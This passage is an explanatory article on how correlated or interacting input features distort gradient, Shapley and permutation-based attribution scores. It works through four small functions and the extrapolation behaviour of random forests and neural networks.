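# How dependence between input features skews gradient and perturbation attributions

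## What attribution methods measure, and two kinds of dependence

A machine-learning model that predicts house prices or labels photographs is a function $f$. It takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the input features, and returns a number $f(x)$, such as a price or a score for the label "cat". A modern neural network has so many parameters that reading them tells a person very little about why it predicted a particular price for a house. Attribution methods instead give each feature a score for its contribution to a single prediction or to the model's overall performance.

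The function alone does not determine what those scores should be. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that there are $d$ unknown scores and only one prediction to derive them from, so infinitely many lists of scores fit. Every method therefore adds a rule for choosing among them. Gradient methods take this rule from calculus, while perturbation methods base it on how removing or replacing a feature changes the prediction.

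### Scores from derivatives

The gradient score of feature $i$ is the partial derivative $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ alone moves a tiny distance from its present value. In a linear model it is simply the coefficient. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But suppose the person has put 1,000 into the first and only 10 into the second. Then 1,050 of the final capital comes from the first investment and 100 from the second. Those figures are the input-times-gradient scores,

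$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Both lists are correct. The gradient helps decide where the next unit of money should go, and the product accounts for the existing total.

Both scores look at the function at one point only, which causes trouble when the function has flattened out there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input such as a black image, and adds up the derivatives along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

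$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the flattened example, the path has length 2, and the function has slope 1 along half of it and slope 0 along the other half, so the feature receives its full credit of 1. The scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the features depends on the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works out the example of $f = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, each feature gets 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from its baseline value.

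### Scores from removal

The plainest perturbation method is leave-one-out. Replace one feature by its baseline value, keep all the others, and record the change in output:

$$f(x) - f(x'_i, x_{-i}),$$

where $x_{-i}$ stands for every feature except $i$. It is closer to the gradient family than it looks. Ancona and colleagues point out that, with a zero baseline, the score equals the input multiplied by the average derivative as that one feature travels from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients also averages derivatives, but it moves all the features together.

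Permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, which are collections of decision trees. One shuffles the column of values for feature $i$, so that each row receives some other row's value, and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(\tilde X_i, X_{-i}))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L(Y, f(X))\big].$$

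Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $L$ is the loss (a measure of error) and $\tilde X_i$ is a fresh draw of the feature, unrelated to the rest of the row. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) calls this change in loss "model reliance".

A different measurement, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), deletes the column, trains a new model without it, and compares the new model's loss with the original's. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) argues that this shows whether the training procedure can produce a model that performs as well without the feature, not how much either model relies on it.

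LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed, removes many features at once. For a text, the method deletes random sets of words, runs the model on each mutilated version, and fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results, giving more weight to versions that resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

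where $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ records which words survive in it, $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to $x$, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated explanations. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions. For images, patches of similar pixels take the place of words, and "removed" means greyed out.

### The Shapley value and its value function

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In attribution the features are the players. Imagine revealing them to the model one at a time, in some order, and noting how much each one changes the output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all $d!$ orders:

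$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big],$$

where $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. Lundberg and Lee brought several existing methods under this scheme in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) and named the resulting scores SHAP values.

The formula requires a choice of value function $v(S)$, which defines the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are known. Most models cannot run with missing inputs, so the missing features $\bar S$ need substitute values. One option is to take these values from a single baseline $x'$, which gives $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$. Marginal sampling draws them from their overall distribution and ignores the known features, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$. Conditional sampling draws them from their distribution given the known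 features, so that $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The two kinds of sampling agree when the features are independent. Otherwise, marginal sampling can produce off-data inputs, which are combinations that the data never or almost never contain, such as a house with the coordinates of an inland town and a distance to the sea of zero.

Attribution methods can give different results even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because that feature is always smaller along the straight path from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each feature, because the output stays at 0 until the second feature is added, whichever order is used. Leave-one-out gives 1 to each, because setting either feature to zero makes the output 0, so the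 scores sum to twice the prediction. Although Sundararajan and colleagues were proposing integrated gradients, they called it "somewhat subjective" to prefer their result to the Shapley one.

### Dependence in the data, interaction in the model

Explanations of why attribution scores mislead often cite feature dependence and interaction. Feature dependence is a statistical relation between input features in the data, such as correlation or duplication. Interaction is a property of the model and means that the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. The two are easy to confuse because interaction can also be described as dependence. For example, Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, define interactions as "the contextual dependence between features that jointly impact predictions".

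Suppose a decorator charges for carpet by area. An extra metre of length adds more to the bill in a wide room than in a narrow one, so length and width interact. They are still independent if, across her jobs, knowing a room's length doesn't help her guess its width. For painting, she charges a fixed sum per door plus a fixed sum per window. Houses with many doors tend to have many windows, so these features are dependent, but they don't interact, because one more window adds the same amount to the bill however many doors there are.

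A function has no interactions when it is a sum of functions of single features, $f(x) = g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$. One can check this from the formula without seeing any data. Dependence between features exists in the data whether or not anyone trains a model.

Real problems usually contain both. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) predict house prices from longitude, latitude and proximity to the ocean. Longitude and latitude are each of limited use alone but highly predictive together, because they fix the location. Ocean proximity is useful alone, but the two coordinates can replace it. A LOCO plot has only one bar per feature, so it doesn't show that the coordinates work together or that they can replace ocean proximity.

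Interaction and dependence can also cancel each other out completely. König and colleagues compare two cases in which the outcome is $Y = X_1 + X_2 + c\,X_1X_2$, with normally distributed features of variance 1. In the first, $c = 0$ and the features are independent. In the second, $c = \sqrt{6}$ and their correlation is 0.5, so there is both interaction and dependence. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance of the outcome and the pair explains all of it. LOCO scores are therefore identical too, because the overlap between the features offsets what the interaction adds to the pair's predictive power. No score computed only from how well subsets of features predict the outcome could distinguish the two cases.

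Whether $f$ has interactions depends only on $f$, but their measured size can also depend on the data. König and colleagues define the "pure" interaction as the part of $f$ that remains after subtracting the best-fitting sum of separate functions. That best fit depends on how the features are distributed, so the size of the interaction does too.

### Three things a score might be meant to estimate

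From here on, skew means a systematic gap between the importance a method reports and the quantity it should estimate, so the term has no meaning until that quantity is named. At least three such quantities are in use, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a case in which they differ. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on records of 25,535 people from an American health survey to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They deliberately left out body mass index (BMI), then asked how important it was.

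If the target is the function's response, meaning how the output changes when one input changes and the others stay fixed, the answer for BMI is exactly zero because BMI does not appear in $f$. A bank customer who has been refused a loan and wants to know what to change needs this quantity, since altering a feature that the bank's model ignores will not help.

The target might instead be the information that a feature carries about the prediction. One simple version is $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_i = x_i] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, the amount by which learning the feature's value shifts one's best guess at the model's output. BMI carries some of this information because it is correlated with features that the model uses, so Shapley values with conditional sampling gave it a nonzero score. Chen and colleagues consider this useful for detecting bias, because a model can rely on a sensitive feature through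 its correlates even after its builders have excluded it. Others think it is an error to credit an unused feature, and the dispute is still open.

The target can also be an association in the world, such as the one between BMI and mortality in a population, with the model serving only as an instrument. A biologist who wants to know which genes are associated with response to a cancer drug isn't interested in the quirks of one fitted model. For squared error, König and colleagues measure the predictive power of a set of features as $\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])$, the part of the outcome's variance that those features explain. This quantity doesn't depend on the model $f$.

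A feature may predict the outcome well alone but add nothing once the others are known. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes that scores for added value, such as LOCO, are appropriate for feature selection, where shared signal is redundant, but can assign zero to features that carry substantial predictive signal. A zero can therefore help someone decide which measurements to stop paying for, but it doesn't show that those measurements are uninformative.

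None of these targets is a causal effect in the world. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of wet ground, which helps predict tomorrow's weather because it reflects today's, even though wetting the ground does not cause rain.

Differences in what attribution methods measure seem to explain much of the disagreement between them. Sarpong and Commey's survey cites a comparison by Krishna and co-workers of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The survey traces such disagreements, and many reported failures, to choices that users rarely state: the value function, the baseline, the path of integration, the way of perturbing the input, and the rule by which some methods pass credit back through a network's layers. Two methods that differ in these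 choices compute different quantities, so we should not expect their scores to match. This explanation seems right, but reporting the choices solves only part of the problem, because an author can report every setting and still present the score as a measure of something it does not measure.

### A method's error and a model's choice

A strange-looking attribution may also accurately describe a strange model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME correctly identified that the classifier had learned an accidental pattern in the dataset, so the result is not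 an attribution error.

In the opposite case, the model is sound but the attribution is false. The zero gradient on the flattened function is an example if the goal is to measure the feature's contribution relative to the baseline. Ribeiro and colleagues describe another example, in which a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Methods that grey out patches cannot explain this model, because the tone is not in any particular patch.

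Feature dependence makes the two cases harder to separate. When several features carry nearly the same information, a model can often reach similar accuracy using any of them. Chen and colleagues note that the lasso, a regression method that favours few nonzero coefficients, selects some features from a correlated group and drops the rest. An attribution of zero to the dropped features correctly describes how the function responds, but it is a poor guide to the biology. The attribution method itself can also go wrong when features are correlated. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that permutation-based tools mislead precisely when flexible learning methods are applied to such features.

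Tests on ordinary trained networks rarely show which of the two has happened. If the network's output score drops after someone deletes the top-ranked pixels, the cause may be lost evidence, or the network may not have been trained on images with holes in them. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no empirical test they could think of separated the artefacts of altering the data from a misbehaving model or a misbehaving attribution method. A function short enough to write out in full removes this ambiguity, because everything about the model is known and any gap between the attribution score and the stated target comes from the method.

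## Four small functions in which the scores can be calculated exactly

Two features are enough to show most of what goes wrong. In the first function, the features are copies of each other. In the second, either feature alone would be enough. The third multiplies the features, and in the fourth, one feature only cancels noise in the other. The table lists the scores from five methods, in the order $(x_1, x_2)$.

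| Function | Input | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Shapley | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates: $11x_1 - 10x_2$, where $x_1 = x_2$ | (1, 1) | (11, −10) | (11, −10) | (11, −10) | (11, −10) | (242, 200) |
| Redundancy: $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Product: $x_1x_2$, correlation 0.9 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (0.55, 0.55) | (3.62, 3.62) |
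| Suppressor: $0.78x_1 - 0.62x_2$ | (1, 1) | (0.78, −0.62) | (0.78, −0.62) | (0.78, −0.62) | (0.78, −0.62) | (2.34, 0.78) |

The baseline is zero throughout. The Shapley column uses marginal sampling, except in the redundancy row, where missing features are set to zero. Permutation importance describes the whole dataset and uses squared error here. In the first three rows, the outcome equals the function's output, so the model's error is zero before any column is shuffled.

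### Duplicated features

Suppose a dataset records the same temperature in two columns, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, so that $x_1 = x_2$ in every row. Now take the family of functions

$$f_k(x) = x_1 + k(x_1 - x_2).$$

The bracket is zero in every row, so the predictions on the data are the same for every $k$, and more rows of the same kind would not help determine it. With $k = 0$ the function uses only the first column, with $k = -1$ only the second, and with $k = -1/2$ it averages them. With $k = 10$ it becomes $11x_1 - 10x_2$.

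The scores, however, depend on $k$. The gradient is $(1+k, -k)$, which is (11, −10) for $k = 10$. Because the function is linear, integrated gradients from zero multiply the gradient by the input, which gives (11, −10) again at (1, 1). Leave-one-out gives the same scores, since setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 11, from 1 to −10, and setting $x_2$ to zero raises it by 10, from 1 to 11. Marginal Shapley values also agree. In a linear function with weights $w_i$, a feature contributes the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so its score is $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$.

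These scores sum to the prediction, 1, for any $k$. A completeness check would therefore not detect a problem even at $k = 1000$, where the scores are (1001, −1000).

Permutation importance is $2(1+k)^2$ for the first column and $2k^2$ for the second, which gives 242 and 200 when $k = 10$. Always guessing the average temperature would give a squared error of 1. Shuffling either of the two identical columns raises the model's squared error to at least 200 times that.

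If the scores are meant to describe the function's response, (11, −10) is correct. If the second sensor failed and read zero, the prediction would jump from 1 to 11, and an engineer would want to know that. If the scores are meant to measure the information a feature carries, or its association with the outcome, the two columns must get equal scores because they contain the same numbers. By that standard, 11 and −10 are far too large in magnitude, and the second has the wrong sign. Conditional sampling gives (0.5, 0.5) for every $k$.

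Training on exact copies probably wouldn't arrive at $k = 10$. A penalty on squared weights selects $k = -1/2$. Without a penalty, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step because the two inputs are always equal, so the difference between the weights stays at its random starting value, which is usually small. Near-copies are more dangerous because when two columns differ by a little measurement noise, an unpenalised regression can fit that noise with large weights of opposite sign.

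### Redundancy in the model

For features that are 0 or 1, $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ is the logical "or". An example is an alarm wired to two smoke detectors, both of which have gone off.

The partial derivatives are $1 - x_2$ and $1 - x_1$, and both are zero at (1, 1). The leave-one-out scores are also zero, because either detector keeps the alarm ringing without the other. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Network Attributions* that gradient and perturbation methods both fail here because they change one input and hold the others fixed, so neither shows an effect where the function is flat along that input.

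Integrated gradients start from (0, 0), where neither detector has gone off, and raise both inputs together. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way, the derivative with respect to each input is $1 - \alpha$, which averages to 1/2 over the path. Each input's Shapley value is also 1/2, because whichever detector is added first takes the output from 0 to 1, the second adds nothing, and each is first in half of the orders.

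*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) gives an equivalent description of the Shapley value that shows more clearly how it treats interactions. The Shapley value splits the output into parts that belong to single features and parts that belong only to combinations, then divides each combination's part equally among its members. In the alarm, each detector's own part is 1 and the pair's part is −1, because two detectors together produce the same output as one. Each detector keeps its own 1 and takes half of the −1.

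Interaction in the model causes the zero scores at (1, 1). The data play no part, so the scores would be the same even if the detectors were in different buildings and statistically independent. The zeros are correct if the question is whether unplugging one particular detector would stop the alarm. They are wrong as an explanation of why the alarm is ringing, because the output exceeds the baseline by 1 and the scores sum to 0. Adding one feature at a time to the baseline, which Enouen and Liu call leave-one-in, has the opposite error. It gives each detector the full 1, for a total of 2.

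A feature that scores zero at one input can still affect the model's output at others. At (1, 0), leave-one-out gives the first detector full credit of 1. Permutation importance averages over such rows too, so it is 0.25 for each detector if both are fair coin flips. A zero Shapley value can mislead in the same way. Enouen and Liu use the function $\cos(2\pi x_1) + \sin(2\pi x_2)$, where the first feature's score is zero at $x_1 = 1/4$ only because the cosine crosses zero there. They recommend checking whether a feature's score varies across the data before concluding that it has no effect.

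### A product

For $f = x_1x_2$ at (2, 1), the gradient is $(x_2, x_1) = (1, 2)$, so each feature's score is the other feature's value. Leave-one-out gives (2, 2), because setting either feature to zero reduces the output from 2 to 0. These scores add up to twice the prediction. Integrated gradients split the prediction equally, giving (1, 1).

Marginal Shapley values are the only scores for this input that depend on the data. Let both features be standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.9. The value function then takes four values:

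$$v(\varnothing) = \mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = 0.9, \quad v(\{1\}) = 2\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0, \quad v(\{2\}) = 0, \quad v(\{1,2\}) = 2.$$

Adding a feature first changes the output from 0.9 to 0, and adding it second changes the output from 0 to 2. Each feature's score is the average of −0.9 and 2, which is 0.55. If the features were independent, $v(\varnothing)$ would be 0 and each score would be 1.

So marginal sampling doesn't remove every effect of feature dependence. When all features are missing, it draws whole rows from the data, and the features in those rows are still dependent. The scores therefore add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction of 0.9. At (1, 1), where the prediction is 1, each score shrinks to 0.05, while integrated gradients from zero would give 0.5 each. Sampling the two columns separately would give $v(\varnothing) = 0$ and scores of (1,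 1) for our original input.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use products to argue that existing scores are biased. At the input (5, 1000), the gradient is (1000, 5), but they say the second feature contributes more. They are right that a gradient doesn't measure contribution, but the claim about the second feature needs a baseline. Integrated gradients assign 2,500 to each feature with the baseline (0, 0), and 2,002 and 2,997 with the baseline (1, 1).

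In their second example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues keep the first feature at 3 and change the other from 5 to 100, with a baseline of (2, 2). The first feature's integrated gradient rises from 3.5 to 51. They call this misleading because the first feature hasn't changed. But the function is a product, so moving the first feature from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when the other feature is 5, and 100 when it is 100. A score for the function's response at that input should also rise.

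They instead want a feature's average effect when someone sets its value and the other features vary as usual. This is a legitimate target, but it works badly for the product in the table. If someone sets $x_1$ to 2, the average output is $2 \times 0 = 0$. The same holds for any other value, so both features would score zero even though the output depends only on them.

The product also shows how duplication and interaction can be confused. Suppose two 0/1 features always agree, so the data contain only (0, 0) and (1, 1). The functions $x_1$, "or" and $x_1x_2$ then give the same prediction in every row. At (1, 1), both the gradient and leave-one-out give (1, 0) for the first function, (0, 0) for "or" and (1, 1) for the product. A reader would conclude that one feature matters, that neither does, or that both do, depending on which function training produced.

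### A suppressor

A suppressor is a feature that is unrelated to the outcome by itself but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe and colleagues, 2013) describes one in brain recordings. One channel picks up the signal plus a strong disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second picks up only that disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best linear model has weights (1, −1). Anyone who treats weights as importance will conclude that both channels record the signal equally strongly. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut the wrong tissue.

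Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, turn this into a model with adjustable numbers. The outcome $y$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2.$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normal with mean zero, standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, and correlation $c$. The second feature is pure noise and is independent of $y$. The best possible classifier predicts from the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where

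$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c s_1/s_2)^2}}.$$

The factor $\alpha$ only scales the weights to length 1. With $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the weights are (0.78, −0.62), so the weighted sum is proportional to $x_1 - 0.8x_2$. Subtracting $0.8x_2$ cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.36. A classifier with $x_1$ alone is right 84% of the time, one with $x_2$ alone does no better than chance, and one with both is right 95% of the time.

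For permutation importance with squared error, Wilming and colleagues derive

$$\mathrm{PI}_1 = 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2, \qquad \mathrm{PI}_2 = 2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2,$$

which gives 2.34 and 0.78. (It is a coincidence that the second figure matches the first weight to two decimals.) The two formulas share the term $2\alpha^2c^2s_1^2$. It measures the harm done by breaking the cancellation, and shuffling either column does that. Only the first column also carries the signal, so only its formula contains $2\alpha$. These figures depend somewhat on the scaling of the weights. Weights fitted by least squares would be (0.74, −0.59), with permutation importances of 2.16 and 0.69.

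Permutation importance therefore always ranks the informative feature first in this model, but gradients can rank the suppressor first. In one of Wilming and colleagues' examples, $c = -0.8$, $s_1^2 = 1$ and $s_2^2 = 0.15$. The formula gives weights of about 0.44 for the informative feature and 0.90 for the suppressor, while the permutation importances are 1.11 and 0.24. Part of the reversal arises because $x_2$ varies less and needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature's noise restores the correct order, at 0.44 and 0.35, but the suppressor's score is still far from zero.

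### Which methods give the suppressor a score

Wilming and colleagues examined more than ten other methods. Because the model is already linear, LIME roughly recovers its weights, including the suppressor's. Partial dependence plots, which show the average output as one feature takes different values while the others vary as usual, slope with $x_2$. Counterfactual explanations give the smallest change that would flip the decision, and that change also involves $x_2$. Pixel flipping, which removes a feature by zeroing its weight, gives the suppressor 0.39, half its permutation importance. The suppressor's Shapley values are nonzero with both marginal and conditional sampling.

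Integrated gradients belong on the same list. The paper's formula for them, which contains squared inputs, doesn't follow from the definition. For a linear model, the definition gives a score of $w_j(x_j - x'_j)$, so the suppressor gets a nonzero score whenever $x_2$ differs from its baseline $x'_2$.

A smaller group of methods gives the suppressor $x_2$ a score of exactly zero. M-plots show the average prediction among cases that share a value of one feature. For $x_2$ that average is always zero, because a high $x_2$ tends to come with a high $x_1$ and the two cancel in the model. The feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) is the standard deviation of the same average, so it is zero too. One version of the Shapley value defines the worth of a set of features as the sum of each feature's weight times its correlation with the outcome. This definition gives $x_2$ zero because $x_2$ is uncorrelated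 with the outcome.

The last method in this group is the activation pattern, which Haufe and colleagues proposed as a replacement for weights. They distinguish a backward model, which recovers a signal from measurements, from a forward model, which describes how the signal shows up in each measurement. The weights belong to the backward model and have two jobs, amplifying the signal and suppressing the noise, and a reader can't tell which job a given weight is doing. The pattern belongs to the forward model:

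$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1},$$

where $W$ holds the weights, $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the features and $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is that of the model's outputs. For a single output, this is proportional to the covariance between each feature and the prediction. In our suppressor model that covariance is $0.78 \times 0.8 - 0.62 = 0$ for $x_2$.

Haufe and colleagues illustrate the difference with simulated data from two conditions. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and the second 0.04, which is sampling noise around zero. The best classifier reaches 0.92 with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, and the pattern is proportional to (1, 0). They add that the weights would be a reliable guide only if the channels were uncorrelated, which they hardly ever are in brain data.

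The pattern also resolves the case of the duplicated temperatures, where it is (1, 1) for every $k$. But it measures only linear association, so it is (0, 0) for the product of two normal features, since neither feature covaries with the output.

### Whether the suppressor's score is an error

Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that standard, the suppressor's score should be zero, so both 0.78 and −0.62 are wrong. The score should also be zero if it is meant to measure the information that $x_2$ alone gives about the prediction, because learning $x_2$ doesn't change the best guess of the output.

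If the score is meant to describe the function's response, −0.62 is exactly right. The model subtracts $x_2$, so its output falls when $x_2$ rises. A score of zero would mislead a developer checking what the model relies on, because a change in how the second channel records the heartbeat would damage the predictions.

The association criterion can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the outcome is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each coin alone is independent of the outcome, so neither could count as important, yet together they determine it. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that they did not study interactions. Their proof that many popular scores are not evidence of association is sound, but it doesn't show that association is what every user of those scores wants to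 know.

Scores could also be meant to measure added predictive value. The suppressor $x_2$ should then get a positive score, because the best classifier trained without it is 84% accurate rather than 95%. Permutation importance has the right sign but overstates the loss. Shuffling $x_2$ lowers the original classifier's accuracy to 78%, which is worse than the accuracy of the classifier trained without $x_2$. The original classifier still subtracts $0.8x_2$, but the shuffled value is unrelated to the noise in $x_1$, so the subtraction adds noise instead of removing it.

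## How perturbation methods come to rely on impossible inputs

Shuffling one column of a table keeps each value genuine but can create impossible combinations of values. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention shuffled datasets that contain retired children and people who left high school before they were born. Permutation importance gives the model's outputs for these rows the same weight as any others. The formulas for the four small functions determine their outputs at such inputs, but a trained model's output there depends on how it happens to extrapolate from its training data.

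### How far the altered rows stray

If two standard normal features have correlation 0.9, their difference $x_1 - x_2$ has variance $1 + 1 - 2(0.9) = 0.2$, so its standard deviation is 0.45. In 99.73% of real rows, the difference is within three standard deviations of zero, between $-1.34$ and $1.34$.

Now shuffle $x_1$. The new value $\tilde x_1$ has nothing to do with $x_2$, so the variance of the difference rises to $1 + 1 = 2$ and its standard deviation to 1.41. The old limit of 1.34 is now only 0.95 standard deviations from the centre. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

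$$P\big(|\tilde x_1 - x_2| > 1.34\big) = 2\,\big(1 - \Phi(0.95)\big) \approx 0.34.$$

About 34% of shuffled rows lie beyond a limit that only 0.27% of real rows cross. For a general correlation $\rho$ the share is $2(1 - \Phi(3\sqrt{1-\rho}))$, which climbs quickly:

| Correlation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled rows beyond the limit | 0.27% | 3.4% | 13% | 34% | 50% | 76% |

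A training set of a few thousand rows will contain almost no feature combinations beyond three standard deviations. That threshold is arbitrary, and a normal distribution makes such combinations rare rather than impossible.

Marginal sampling of a single missing feature is equivalent to shuffling it, so the same figures apply. Zeroing moves rows less far from the data on average. When $x_1$ is set to its mean of 0 and $x_2$ is unchanged, only 18% of rows cross the limit, because most values of $x_2$ are also near 0. Those that do are mainly unusual rows, which are often the ones people want explained. For a row at (2, 2), zeroing the first feature gives (0, 2). Real rows with $x_2 = 2$ have an average $x_1$ of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44, so 0 is about four standard deviations too low. Where zero isn't the mean, zeroing may produce impossible inputs even without correlation. For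 example, a patient with a blood pressure of zero is outside the data whatever the other columns contain.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss on the rows in the dataset. That loss doesn't include the model's output at points far from all of those rows, so two models can give the same outputs on the data and different outputs elsewhere, as the duplicated-temperature functions did.

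Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, put a limit on how much this can matter. Let $v_f(S)$ and $v_{f'}(S)$ be the value functions of two models whose outputs lie between $-B$ and $B$, and let $Q$ be the probability that a filled-in input lands in some region $R$. Then

$$|v_f(S) - v_{f'}(S)| \le Q\,\max_{x \in R}|f(x) - f'(x)| + 2B(1 - Q).$$

Suppose the two models agree exactly inside the three-standard-deviation band, so the first term is zero. With correlation 0.9, marginal sampling puts 34% of its inputs outside the band on average. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the value functions can then differ by up to 0.68 on average, even though the models give identical predictions for 99.73% of real rows. Lin and colleagues conclude that, with baseline values or marginal sampling, two models are certain to get similar attributions only if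 their predictions are similar everywhere, including where there are no data. People can also deliberately make a model's explanations misleading by changing its outputs where there are no data.

The bound describes the worst case, where the model's values in the empty regions can be arbitrary. With ordinary training, those values depend instead on the kind of model.

### Trees reach for the nearest data, networks drift

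Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, study a case where the outcome is $x_1$ plus a little noise and $x_2$ has no effect. Both features lie between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.9, so the 200 training points form a band along the diagonal of a square, leaving two corners empty. They trained a random forest on such data and repeated this 100 times. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on $x_1$ where there were data, but on both features in the empty corners.

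This follows from the way a tree predicts. A tree cuts the square into rectangles, called leaves, and its prediction anywhere in a leaf is the average outcome of the training points inside:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{1}{|L(x)|}\sum_{i \in L(x)} y_i,$$

where $L(x)$ is the set of training points that share a leaf with $x$. Every leaf must contain some training points, so a leaf that covers an empty corner has to stretch until it reaches the band.

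At the point (0.1, 0.9), the correct prediction is 0.1. A tree whose leaf stretches downwards from there to include training points near (0.1, 0.1) predicts about 0.1, while a tree whose leaf stretches sideways to include points near (0.9, 0.9) predicts about 0.9. A forest contains both kinds of tree, partly because each split is limited to a random subset of the features, so some splits have to use $x_2$. If a quarter of the trees predict 0.9, the forest predicts $0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.3$. Shuffling $x_2$ can move a row from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), which changes the prediction from 0.1 to 0.3 and gives $x_2$ a positive importance even though it is irrelevant.

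Neural networks have no leaves, and their outputs continue smoothly into the corners, but the data don't determine in which direction. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou trained 100 small networks, with 20 hidden units each, on the same problem and found that their predictions disagreed sharply away from the band. They suspect that the networks behave something like a high-degree polynomial, which swings wildly outside the range of its data, but they don't test this.

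One might hope that such errors would average out, since one network is too high in a corner and another too low. With squared error they don't. Write $g$ for the true relationship, $e = f - g$ for the model's error, and $\tilde x$ for a row after shuffling. On fresh data, permutation importance equals

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(g(\tilde x) - g(x))^2\big] + \Big(\mathbb{E}[e(\tilde x)^2] - \mathbb{E}[e(x)^2]\Big) + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g(\tilde x) - g(x))\,e(\tilde x)\big].$$

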